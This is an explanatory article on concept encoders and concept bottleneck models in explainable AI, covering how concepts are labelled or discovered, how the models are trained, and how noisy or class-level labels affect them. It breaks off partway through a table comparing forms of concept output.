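# Concept encoders: mapping raw inputs to human-understandable concepts, with and without concept labels

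## What a concept encoder is and how labelled and discovered concepts differ

A concept encoder is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a raw input such as a photograph and returns a short list of scores for properties that a person can recognise and name. Concept encoders belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable. They let people discuss a prediction in terms such as "red wing" or "bone spur" instead of pixel brightness. Developers build them in two main ways. They can choose the concepts in advance and train the encoder on examples that people have labelled, or search an already trained network for recurring structure and then name what they find.

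### From pixels to concepts, and from concepts to a prediction

A colour photograph of a bird at 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A birdwatcher would describe the same photograph with a handful of properties, such as a red wing and a hooked beak. Caltech publishes a collection of 11,788 bird photographs covering 200 species, each labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes of this kind. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) used 112 of these attributes as concepts, so an encoder for its setting turns the photograph's 150,528 numbers into 112 values, one for each concept.

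Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, write the encoder as a function g: X → C, where the input space X contains every possible photograph and the concept space C contains every possible list of concept scores. A score usually lies between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A second function, the task predictor f: C → Y, turns the scores into the final answer, here the species, so the whole model is f(g(x)). When the prediction depends on the input only through the concept scores, Koh and colleagues call the model a concept bottleneck model. The letters vary from paper to paper. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, use g for the part that makes the final prediction, nearly the reverse of the usage here.

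The split is useful when f is simple enough to read. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with fruit described by the concepts soft, round and yellow. Their rule for a banana is "not round and yellow", which doesn't use softness. Suppose that an encoder returns 0.2 for round and 0.9 for yellow. In the version of fuzzy logic that they use for their experiments, "not round" is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and "and" takes the smaller of two values, so the banana score is 0.8. A reader can see that the score for round limited the result. The rule doesn't show whether 0.2 was the right score for round, because that depends entirely on the encoder g.

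Pixels cannot play the same role, because a red value of 137 could come from a wing, a branch or an evening sky. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, require that an example of a concept be meaningful on its own. They note that a single pixel may not meet this requirement, while a group of pixels showing a texture or part of an object does. Saliency maps, a popular kind of explanation, are heat maps of how important each pixel is for a prediction. They show where the important pixels are but not which property mattered there, so a bright patch over a wing could reflect its red colour or its pointed shape. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, add that each map covers a single picture, so a person has to go through the pictures one by one to reach a conclusion about a whole class. Ghorbani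 and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim's group in which people who saw identical explanations of this type confidently found support for contradictory conclusions.

Researchers do not agree on how to define a concept. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, defines it as any notion that natural language can describe. Kůr and colleagues define it as any function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1. Their definition is easier to work with mathematically, but it includes functions that nobody could name, such as one that returns 1 whenever the top-left pixel is darker than the bottom-right one. Here, a concept is a property of an input that a person can recognise and name, which is closer to Schwalbe's usage.

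### Layers, embeddings and distance

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, forms many weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The list an inner layer produces is the embedding of the input at that layer. Many papers use "activations" or "latent representation" for the same thing, and "latent space" for the space of all such lists.

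A classifier is a function that assigns an input to a category. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies each entry of an embedding by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. Its boundary in the embedding space is flat, with the "yes" cases on one side.

Training adjusts the weights until a measure of error, called the loss, is small. Suppose an encoder gives "red wing" a score of 0.3 on a photograph whose label is 1. With squared error, the loss is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, and a score of 0.9 would reduce it to 0.01. The training program computes the loss over many examples, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Koh and colleagues use one loss for each concept and another for the final prediction, so the same procedure can fit g, f or both.

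Distances between embeddings make it possible to find concepts without labels. Distances between raw images are of little use, because moving the camera slightly would change almost every pixel value while the bird stayed the same. Ghorbani and colleagues rely on an earlier finding about networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the final layers of these networks, the Euclidean distance between two embeddings (the square root of their summed squared differences) is a good guide to how similar the two images look to people. Earlier layers are better at matching textures and colours, and later ones at matching objects. Ghorbani and colleagues say the most important limit on their method is how reliably the network measures similarity. A network that has learned to ignore some difference will place images that differ in that way close together, even if a person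 would separate them at once.

### Two sources of concepts

Barbiero and colleagues describe two ways to obtain concepts. When concept labels exist, training can push the encoder's output g(x) towards the true concept values c, so that g(x) ≈ c. Without labels, people can still extract concepts from a pre-trained network by naming clusters of neighbouring points among its embeddings.

When concepts are labelled, each training example consists of an input x, its concept labels c and its task label y. The concepts are chosen before training, and the encoder learns to detect only those. After training, it predicts the concepts of new inputs without needing labels.

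The weakness of this route is that people have to list the concepts beforehand. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the possible concepts may be unlimited and that people may pick the wrong ones. In their results for an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the most important concept for predicting "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They inspected 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. Someone listing basketball concepts beforehand would surely include the ball but could easily leave out the jersey.

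Concept discovery starts from a trained network. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021), a method for networks that work on graphs such as molecules, describes clustering as a mapping from the embedding space to the concept space. The network computes an embedding for a new input, and the cluster that the embedding falls into is the concept. If the distances from an embedding to three cluster centres are 0.4, 2.1 and 3.0, the input belongs to the first cluster and its concept scores are (1, 0, 0). So discovery also yields an encoder g, consisting of the network up to the chosen layer and a rule for assigning clusters, although nobody trained it to detect particular concepts.

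At that point, people still have to look at the first cluster's members and name it, and they do not always choose the same name. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants sets of image segments, each set drawn from one discovered concept, and asked for a one-word description. On average, 56% gave the most frequent word or a synonym of it, which is fair agreement for free answers and suggests that the clusters capture something people can see. For one set, however, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These names are not interchangeable, because a photograph of someone seen from behind is a positive example of "person" and a negative example of "face". In their review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) also warn that discovered concepts still have to be labelled manually and that some may be uninterpretable.

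| | Labelled concepts | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|
| What the route needs | Inputs with labels for concepts chosen in advance | A trained network and inputs to pass through it |
| What it returns | A score for each chosen concept | Groups or directions among the embeddings, from which scores for new inputs follow |
| Who supplies the meaning | The people who choose and label the concepts, before training | The people who inspect and name the groups, after the search |

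Kůr and colleagues show that one formula covers both labelled and discovered concepts. It computes a concept score by passing the output of a network's early layers through a further function, the concept extractor. Their examples differ in how developers obtain the extractor. When concepts are labelled, developers fit the extractor to the labels and can then count the encoder's mistakes on photographs it has not seen. Koh and colleagues report that their encoders get about 3% of the bird attributes wrong. A discovered cluster has no such error rate until somebody names it and labels some examples under that name. Until then, researchers can only use other measures, such as how alike the members of the cluster are.

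### Built in or added afterwards

Concept methods differ in whether the concepts come from labels and in whether the model uses them to make its predictions. Kůr and colleagues treat these two choices as independent, and all four combinations exist. A post-hoc explanation interprets a trained model without changing it. Other methods build the concepts into the model, as a concept bottleneck does, and reviewers call these "ante-hoc" or "explainable by design". Koh and colleagues use labels and build the concepts in. Kim and colleagues use labels post hoc. In their method, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and measures how strongly a trained classifier's prediction of "zebra" responds to stripes. Ghorbani and colleagues find their clusters post hoc, without labels.

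Sources disagree on how to classify the remaining combination, in which a model forms concepts without concept labels while it learns its task. Magister and colleagues list a 2018 method of this kind, by David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola, as supervised. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists it as unsupervised, which seems more accurate because its training data include task labels but no concept labels.

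Kim and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods suit people who have a model that performs well and do not want to retrain it. However, the explanations can be wrong about the model, and Koh and colleagues note that such methods fail when the network has not learned the concept in question. To see how much an ordinary bird classifier had learned about 112 attributes, they fitted linear classifiers to its embeddings. These got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for networks trained on the attributes directly. Because the test covered only linear classifiers, the embeddings may still contain the missing information in a form that a more flexible classifier could use.

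### Two senses of "concept vector"

The literature uses "concept vector" in two senses. The first is the list of concept scores for one input, as when Koh and colleagues write c for "a vector of k concepts". The second is a vector in the embedding space that represents a single concept, such as the concept activation vector of Kim and colleagues. To find the vector for "striped", they train a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of striped pictures from those of random pictures, then take the vector perpendicular to the boundary that points towards the striped side. Schwalbe's review uses the second sense, as does *FACE* (2025), a method for discovering concepts.

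In the bird example, the list of concept scores has 112 entries and changes from photograph to photograph. The vector in the embedding space has one entry for each unit in the layer, perhaps 2,048, and stays the same for every photograph. From here on, "concept vector" means only the list of scores for one input, and the vector in the embedding space is called a "concept direction".

For example, an embedding might have just two entries, (2, 1), and a concept direction might be (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. If the classifier's constant is −1, the total is 1.0, and the concept counts as present because this is above zero. Each direction produces one entry of the concept vector, so a 112-entry vector needs 112 directions.

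### From attributes in 2009 to deep networks

Computer-vision researchers were already using concepts around 2009, but called them "attributes". *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) describes a system for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The system first computed low-level features, such as pixel intensities and edge directions, from regions of the face. Sixty-five classifiers then turned these features into scores for attributes such as "bald" or "eyeglasses", and a final classifier compared the scores of the two photographs. This is f(g(x)), except that the input is a pair of images. The system lowered the error rate on a standard benchmark by 23.92% relative to the previous best. Accuracy in detecting individual attributes ranged from 64% for wavy hair to 95.5% for colour photographs.

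The labels were the main bottleneck. Each attribute took at least 1,000 examples, and the team kept a label only if three online workers agreed on it. They collected over 125,000 labels in a month for less than $5,000, which is cheap, but crowd workers could do the job because attributes such as a moustache are easy to recognise. Other concepts need expert labellers, such as the signs of arthritis that radiologists grade on the X-rays in Koh and colleagues' other experiment.

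Kumar and colleagues also tried to avoid attribute labels, partly because many cues to identity are hard to put into words. Their "simile" classifiers learned to recognise similarity to part of a reference person's face, so a new face might be described as having a mouth like Barack Obama's. These classifiers needed only photographs of known people and reduced the error by 26.34%, slightly more than the attribute classifiers had. Using both together reduced it by 31.68%. Similes are not discovered concepts in the sense used here, because the researchers chose the reference people beforehand, but they show that a classifier can benefit from a description that isn't a list of ordinary words.

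In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used attributes to recognise animals for which they had no training images. They assembled over 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and a table linking the animals to 85 attributes. A system that has learned the attributes from some of the animals can recognise another from its row in the table. Work on discovering attributes from data also began early. Parikh, Kovashka and colleagues (2012) mention work from 2010 that searched the web for attributes instead of defining them by hand.

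Neural networks trained end to end, from pixels to the answer, soon became more accurate than these systems. According to Koh and colleagues, this left the impression that using concepts reduces accuracy, and concept models remained popular mainly for tasks with very few examples per class. Schwalbe's review describes how researchers returned to concepts. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues matched single units of trained image networks with labelled visual concepts. In 2018 Kim and colleagues, among others, replaced single units with directions across a whole layer, and a year later Ghorbani and colleagues removed the need for labels. Koh and colleagues then returned to the 2009 arrangement with a modern network in place of g. Each of Kumar's classifiers chose up to six hand-designed features, whereas the bird encoder is a deep network that learns its own features from the pixels. Converting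 an ordinary network requires giving one layer exactly one unit per concept and adding a loss that pulls each unit towards its label.

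## Training a concept encoder on concept labels

Much later work follows the procedure Koh and colleagues used to convert ordinary image classifiers into concept encoders. Somebody has to choose the concepts and label the training examples before a developer can resize a layer and add the concept losses. The accuracy results from the 2020 experiments are out of date, but researchers still test new methods on the bird labels that Koh's group prepared, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have found serious problems with labels of this kind.

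### Choosing the concepts and collecting labels

Choosing concepts is easiest when practitioners already share a list. Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale by looking for features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have the disease or are at risk of it, recorded 18 such features alongside the grade. Koh and colleagues drew 36,369 data points from this study, each covering one knee of one patient at one visit. Where no list exists, they suggest asking people to produce one. In a 2015 study by Justin Cheng and Michael Bernstein, crowd workers compared pairs of examples and named what distinguished them. The answers became the concepts for models for tasks such as telling honest reviews from deceptive ones.

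The x-ray labels were incomplete because radiologists had assessed most of the 18 features only in participants who reached grade 2 or higher in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues filled in zeros for everybody else, assuming that their knees did not show the features. As a result, the concepts could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged these grades and used a scale from 0 to 3. They also dropped eight features, including cysts and calcified cartilage, that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. There were too few positive examples to learn these features, and including them made the grade predictions worse. The resulting encoder predicts only the other ten features, so it cannot report a cyst.

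Each attribute label for the 11,788 bird photographs came from a single crowd worker who was not a birding expert. Some workers described a species' belly as red and others as rufous, a reddish brown. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if most photographs of a species were labeled "black wing", all of them received that label, and otherwise none did. They then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 of the 200 species, which cut the list from 312 to 112.

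Labels that apply to a whole species in this way are called class-level labels, and labels that describe a single photograph or x-ray are called instance-level labels. Collecting class-level labels directly takes far less work. A table of 200 species by 112 attributes has 22,400 entries, whereas labelling the 11,788 photographs separately takes about 1.3 million judgements. In Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), the successor to the animal collection of Lampert and colleagues, a table with 4,250 entries covers 37,322 images. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* says that supervised concept extraction scales poorly because of the human effort annotation requires, which helps explain why class-level labels are still used. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, uses them for both the birds and the animals.

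### Resizing a layer and adding a loss for each concept

Koh and colleagues started from two networks pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet-18 for the x-rays and Inception-v3 for the birds. They gave one layer k units, one per concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the unit outputs a logit, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the logit grows.

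The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is binary cross-entropy. If p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, the loss is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when the label is 0. The table shows an example for a photograph with three concepts.

| Concept | Logit | Probability | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 2.0 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.127 |
| Hooked beak | −1.0 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.313 |
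| Striped back | 0.5 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.474 |

The losses sum to 0.914. The encoder is on the correct side of 0.5 for all three concepts, but its uncertainty still adds to the loss, most of all for "striped back". The slope of this loss with respect to a logit is the probability minus the label, which gives −0.119, 0.269 and −0.378. Training moves each logit against its slope, so it lowers the hooked-beak logit and raises the other two, with the largest change to the striped-back logit.

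Rare concepts need a correction at this step too. If a concept is present in one photograph out of ten, an encoder that always answers "absent" is right 90% of the time but never detects the concept. The bird concepts had about nine absent labels for every present one on average, so Koh and colleagues weighted each concept's loss by its imbalance. With a weight of 9 on the present labels, the photographs with the concept count as much in total as those without it. They used squared error for the x-ray concepts, which are grades of severity instead of yes-or-no answers.

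### Independent, sequential and joint training

The encoder outputs only a concept vector, so a developer must also train the task predictor f to predict a species or an arthritis grade. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to do this. In the formulas, L_C is the sum of the concept losses for one example, L_Y is the loss on the final prediction, and Σ denotes the sum over all training examples.

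| Training | What the encoder g minimises | What the task predictor f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g already trained and fixed |
| Joint | Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] | The same sum, at the same time as g |

In independent training, f learns from the true labels c and receives the encoder's output only when the finished model is used. If the encoder tends to output only 0.6 for a clearly visible hooked beak, f may treat that 0.6 as weaker evidence than it is, because it learned from examples where a visible hooked beak was labeled 1.

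Sequential training fixes this by training f on the encoder's own scores, so f can learn that a score of 0.6 from this encoder is strong evidence. The encoder is the same as in independent training.

Joint training also lets the encoder adapt to the task, because the species loss passes back through f into g. A concept score may move away from its label if that helps identify the species. The weight λ sets how heavily the concept loss is weighted. With a task loss of 0.60 and the concept loss of 0.914 from the example, λ = 0.5 gives a joint loss of 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.914 = 1.057. With λ = 0.01, the joint loss is 0.609, and the concepts contribute less than 2% of it. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary classifier in which one layer has one unit per concept, while a very large λ gives sequential training. Because the scores can move away from their labels, they can also carry information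 about the species that the concept names do not express, which researchers call information leakage.

For classification, an independently trained f receives zeros and ones during training, whereas Koh and colleagues fed f the raw logits in the sequential and joint models. In the joint bird model, logits gave more accurate species predictions than probabilities did, but they complicate corrections.

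### The 2020 results on x-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues set aside test data for both tasks, and no x-ray patient appeared in both the training and the test data. They measured x-ray errors as root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and truth. An error of 0.42 on the grade is less than half a step on the scale from 0 to 3. They rescaled the concepts to a standard deviation of 1, so an error of 0.53 is about half a standard deviation. The "standard" model is the same network trained without a concept loss. Its concept errors come from linear probes, which are linear classifiers or regressions fitted to its embeddings after training.

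| Model | X-ray grade (RMSE) | X-ray concepts (RMSE) | Bird species wrong | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the x-rays, where the sequential and joint models were slightly better than the standard one. On the birds, the joint model's species error was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard model's, and the independent and sequential models' errors were about 6.5 points higher. Koh and colleagues describe the bottleneck models as competitive, which is fair for the x-rays and for the joint bird model. The results may differ because the ten x-ray concepts are the features radiologists use to assign the grade, whereas the 112 bird attributes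 leave out much of what distinguishes the 200 species.

Training the encoders on concept labels made their concept predictions more accurate than those of the linear probes on both tasks. On the birds, the average F1 score, which penalises both missed attributes and false alarms, was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues also built a multi-task model, which predicts the concepts alongside the species rather than predicting the species from the concepts. It had the lowest species error, at 16.2%. However, changing its concept predictions has no effect on its species prediction, so nobody can correct the species by correcting the concepts.

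Concept labels can also replace some training examples. On the x-rays, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data performed about as well as the standard model trained on all of it. This is useful in medicine because a new x-ray requires another patient and another dose of radiation, while a radiologist can add a few more grades to an existing image with comparatively little effort. There was no such saving on the bird images, where the joint and standard models were more accurate than the other two at every data size. The joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard one only when data were scarce.

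Koh and colleagues give a simplified analysis of when concepts should help. They assume that the concepts and the target are linear functions of d input numbers plus random noise, and that the amount of training data grows without limit. The extra error of the independent bottleneck, divided by that of the standard model, is then at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in the target and σ_C² that of the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.11/1.1 = 0.1, a tenfold reduction. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, the bound rises to about 0.5. Real images do not fit these assumptions, but the analysis does suggest why clean concept labels are so valuable.

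In their last test, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, such as a forest path, with one type of scene per species in training. At test time they shuffled the pairing, so a species that had always appeared on forest paths might now appear in coffee shops. The standard model misidentified the species in 62.7% of images, and the bottleneck models in 48.2% to 49.6%. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so each attribute appears against many backgrounds in training, and the background is a poor guide to it. The bottleneck models still used the background to some extent, since they got nearly half the images wrong and their concept error doubled to about 7%. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect every set of concepts to have the same effect.

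### Correcting concepts after training

An intervention replaces a predicted concept score with a corrected value and recomputes the final prediction. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can set that score to "absent" and check whether the predicted grade falls. The correction changes only the inputs to f. It requires no assumption about cause and effect in the knee, so it can help even when the concept is a symptom instead of a cause.

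Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded labels. On the x-rays they corrected concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one that had helped most on separate validation data. Two corrections reduced the error on the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any correction but the best after all ten, because its task predictor was trained on recorded labels, while those of the other two were trained on predicted scores.

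Correcting concept scores can also increase a model's error. As a control, Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, so that the final grade counted for much more than the concepts. Replacing its concept scores with true values slightly increased its error, because the task predictor had learned to use scores that no longer measured the named concepts. Corrections also worked less well with a linear task predictor than with a small neural network, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

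Setting concepts by hand took an extra step for the bird models, because f takes logits as input in the sequential and joint models. Setting the hooked-beak logit to 1 would give a probability of only 0.731, and setting it to 0 would give 0.5, which means the concept is as likely to be present as absent. Koh and colleagues instead collected the logits that the encoder gave each concept across the training photographs. They set the logit to the 95th percentile of these values for a present concept and to the 5th percentile for an absent one. This rule is less reliable for the rarest concepts. A concept present in 10 of 200 species appears in about 5% of the photographs, so its 95th percentile lies right on the border between birds that have it and birds that don't.

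They also corrected related attributes together, because a person looking at a wing reports its colour rather than answering a yes-or-no question about each colour. Corrections improved the independent and sequential bird models but not the joint one. Corrections worked better when they connected f in a joint model to the probabilities instead of the logits, but the species error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

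Each correction takes someone's time, so the order matters. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed choosing the next concept separately for each image. Their score for a concept adds two quantities and subtracts a cost:

- The uncertainty of the prediction, measured as entropy. In the three-concept example, the entropies are 0.36 for the red wing, 0.58 for the hooked beak and 0.66 for the striped back, so the striped back comes first on this measure. The maximum, at a probability of 0.5, is 0.69.
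- The expected change in the probability of the currently predicted class once the true value is known.
- The price of asking, since a nurse can spot a pacemaker on a chest x-ray, while other findings need a radiologist.

The expected change can understate a concept's importance, because the formula averages over the possible answers before comparing the result with the current prediction. Suppose that the predicted species has a probability of 0.55, which would rise to 0.70 if the back is striped and fall to 0.20 if it isn't. With a 0.622 chance of stripes, the average is 0.51, so the concept scores only 0.04 although either answer would change the prediction a great deal. Even so, Chauhan and colleagues report that with five corrections, the combined rule reached accuracy 5–10% above competing methods on the birds, the knee x-rays and a set of chest x-rays.

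### Class-level labels that contradict the photograph

Majority voting labels every photograph of a species as showing the species' typical features, even when a feature is not visible. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor et al., 2026) compared the class-level bird labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found that they agreed on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Including only labels that the annotators were certain of raised agreement to only about 84%, so annotator uncertainty is not the main explanation for the disagreement.

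Much of the disagreement comes from poses that hide a part of the bird. A bird photographed in deep grass can carry a class-level label for leg colour even when its legs are hidden. Voting also erases differences within a species. If only a minority of a species' photographs show males with a bright crown, the vote marks the bright crown as absent in every photograph of the species. The annotators also made mistakes. In one photograph that shows only a head, someone had labelled the body and the tail.

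These findings change what the 3% concept error means. An encoder that reported every photograph exactly as its annotator did would agree with the class-level labels about 82% of the time, compared with about 97% for Koh's encoders. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that an encoder can score far above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species, including features it cannot see in the photograph. Because the class-level labels give every species its own fixed concept vector, an encoder could reach 100% by recognising the species and looking up its vector.

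Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well the annotations alone identify the species. They trained three kinds of classifier on only the true annotations of each photograph, and the best identified the species 37.5% of the time. Widely used concept models exceed 70%. They note that 37.5% is not a strict limit, since the annotations contain errors and an image model may detect degrees of redness that a yes-or-no label doesn't record. Still, the gap is large enough that the named concepts alone are unlikely to explain the concept models' higher accuracy. They also built encoders that compute each concept score from a small patch of the image, so that they could see which patch was used. When trained on class-level labels, these encoders often used the bird's head to score concepts about the body, wing and tail.

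The same problem makes corrections look better than they are. When an experimenter corrects a score with the class-level label, the new value gives information about the species even if the photograph does not. Koh and colleagues partly guarded against this by setting the corrected value to "absent" when the part was invisible, and acknowledged that their bird results were optimistic. A birdwatcher would report what is in the picture and sometimes be wrong, so the gain from corrections would probably be smaller.

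A developer who can collect instance-level labels should therefore use them, at least for concepts that vary within a class. An easier improvement is to leave a concept out of the loss when the part it describes is out of view. The bird dataset records visibility, but Koh and colleagues used this information only for corrections, not in training. The developer should expect either change to lower species accuracy, because the encoder loses a shortcut that was helping it.

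### Noisy annotations

Wrong labels are common outside the bird data too. *Hide and Seek* (2026) lists concepts with unreliable labels in Broden, the labelled image collection that David Bau's group assembled for its 2017 work on single units, and shows mislabelled examples for each. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, point out that training itself creates label errors. Developers routinely crop training images at random to make networks more robust. If a crop cuts off a bird's tail, the image still keeps the label "long tail", so even perfect annotations become partly wrong.

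Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage by flipping each concept label at random with a fixed probability and training models on the result. They mainly used independent training, with Inception-v3 as the encoder and a linear f. Species accuracy on the birds was 74.3% with clean labels, and fell to 57.7% with 10% of the concept labels flipped, 50.3% with 20%, 23.3% with 30% and 4.0% with 40%. Flipping the species labels instead did comparatively little harm. On AwA2, flipping 30% of the concept labels lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 51 points on the birds, perhaps because telling 50 kinds of animal apart requires less precise concept vectors than telling 200 bird species apart.

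Even 10% label noise has a large effect, and the effect is worse for rare concepts. If 100 of 1,000 photographs show a hooked beak, flipping 10% of the labels leaves 90 of those 100 labelled "present" and adds 90 false ones from the other 900, so half of the "present" labels are wrong. Flipping 40% leaves 60 correct "present" labels and adds 360 false ones.

Average concept accuracy understates the damage to some concepts. At 40% noise it was still 85.4%, down from 96.5%, but Park and colleagues found that about 23% of the concepts accounted for nearly all of the loss. Accuracy was 39.6% on these "susceptible" concepts and 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most for predicting the species were all susceptible. Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous in meaning. Given the arithmetic above, rarity probably contributes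 too, and they note that noise obscures rare but informative concepts.

Their comparison of the training schemes is the most useful result for a developer. At 40% noise on the birds:

| Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 85.4% | 4.0% |
| Sequential | 85.4% | 6.1% |
| Joint | 57.3% | 50.1% |

Half of the joint model's species predictions are correct, but its concept accuracy is close to that of a coin toss, so the explanations attached to those predictions are almost worthless. This is possible because its concept scores can encode species information that doesn't match the concepts' names. Joint training has by far the most robust species accuracy, so a developer who suspects noisy labels and checks only that accuracy would choose the model with the worst concepts.

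Correcting concepts after training does not fully repair the damage either. With clean labels, correcting every concept raised species accuracy to 99.8%, partly because the labels were class-level. After training with 40% noise, correcting every concept gave only 53.1%, less than the model trained on clean labels achieved with no corrections. The task predictor had learned its weights from noisy labels, and correcting its inputs does not change those weights. Models trained on noisy labels were also more sensitive to mistakes by the person correcting them.

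At moderate noise, the choice of which concepts to correct makes a large difference. With 20% noise, correcting ten random concepts raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%, while correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised it to 82.0%. Park and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each training update at slightly perturbed weights where the loss is higher, and so favours solutions that are less sensitive to small changes. On its own, it improved accuracy by about four points at 20% noise, and at 40% noise accuracy was still only 5%.

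How far these numbers apply to real datasets depends on the kind of error. Park and colleagues flipped labels independently of the picture, after Koh's majority vote. If the errors had been in the original annotations, the vote would have removed most of them at the lower noise rates, because each species has about 30 training photographs. Independent flips resemble the errors in a dataset where each image is labelled once, as a single radiologist did for most of the knee x-ray features. The decline was similar when Park and colleagues confined the flips to groups of related attributes, such as wing colours.

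Penaloza and colleagues tried a more realistic pattern of label errors. The bird annotators had rated their confidence from 1 to 4, so they flipped 10% of the labels rated 4, 20% of those rated 3, and so on. With joint training, species accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 73.3%, but the area under the curve for concepts, which is the chance that a photograph with the concept scores higher than one without it, fell from 0.937 to 0.876. This is a milder version of what Park and colleagues saw in joint training.

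They also proposed a different concept loss, adapted from a method for training language models on people's preferences. During training, a random yes or no is drawn for a concept using the encoder's probability, and the update moves that probability towards the label only if the draw doesn't match it. When the encoder gives the labelled answer a probability of 0.3, binary cross-entropy pulls with a strength of 0.7 every time, while the new loss pulls with an average strength of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Once the encoder gives the label 0.9, the strength is 0.1 for binary cross-entropy and 0.01 on average for the new loss.

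Penaloza and colleagues prove that noisy labels shift this loss's updates less from those that clean labels would produce. The proof is limited support for the loss, because the loss also reduces the influence of correct labels. The experiments are better evidence. Under the confidence-based noise, the new loss gave 79.3% species accuracy and an area under the curve of 0.913. It also beat cross-entropy on clean bird labels, 80.0% to 75.3%. On a celebrity-face dataset with only six concepts, it raised task accuracy but slightly worsened concept predictions.

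Language models also make errors when they label concepts. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to mark which of the 112 attributes each bird species has, and trained a model on the answers. It reached 68.5% species accuracy, 5.8 points below the model trained on human labels. They report that ChatGPT's labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time. Random guessing would match about half of a list of yes-or-no labels, so this figure probably measures overlap between the attributes marked as present, rather than agreement across all labels. Either way, ChatGPT's labels differed greatly from the human ones, which would have been hard to tell from species accuracy alone.

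## Choosing how each concept is represented and limiting leakage

Park and colleagues trained a joint model on very noisy labels. It predicted half of the bird species correctly, although its concept accuracy was close to that of a coin toss. Its concept scores must have carried information about the species that the concept names do not express. How much information a score can carry depends partly on its form, which can be a hard 0 or 1, a probability, an unbounded logit, or an embedding paired with a probability.

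### Four forms of output

The table shows each form for a photograph in which the encoder gives "red wing" a probability of 0.75.

| Form | Example | What the task predictor can use | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard value | 1 | Whether the concept is present | Everything the task predictor receives |
| Probability | 0.75 | Presence, and the exact size of the score | The number, but not why it is 0.75 instead of 0.95 |
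| Logit | 1.10 | The same, with no upper or lower limit | The number, after converting it to a probability |
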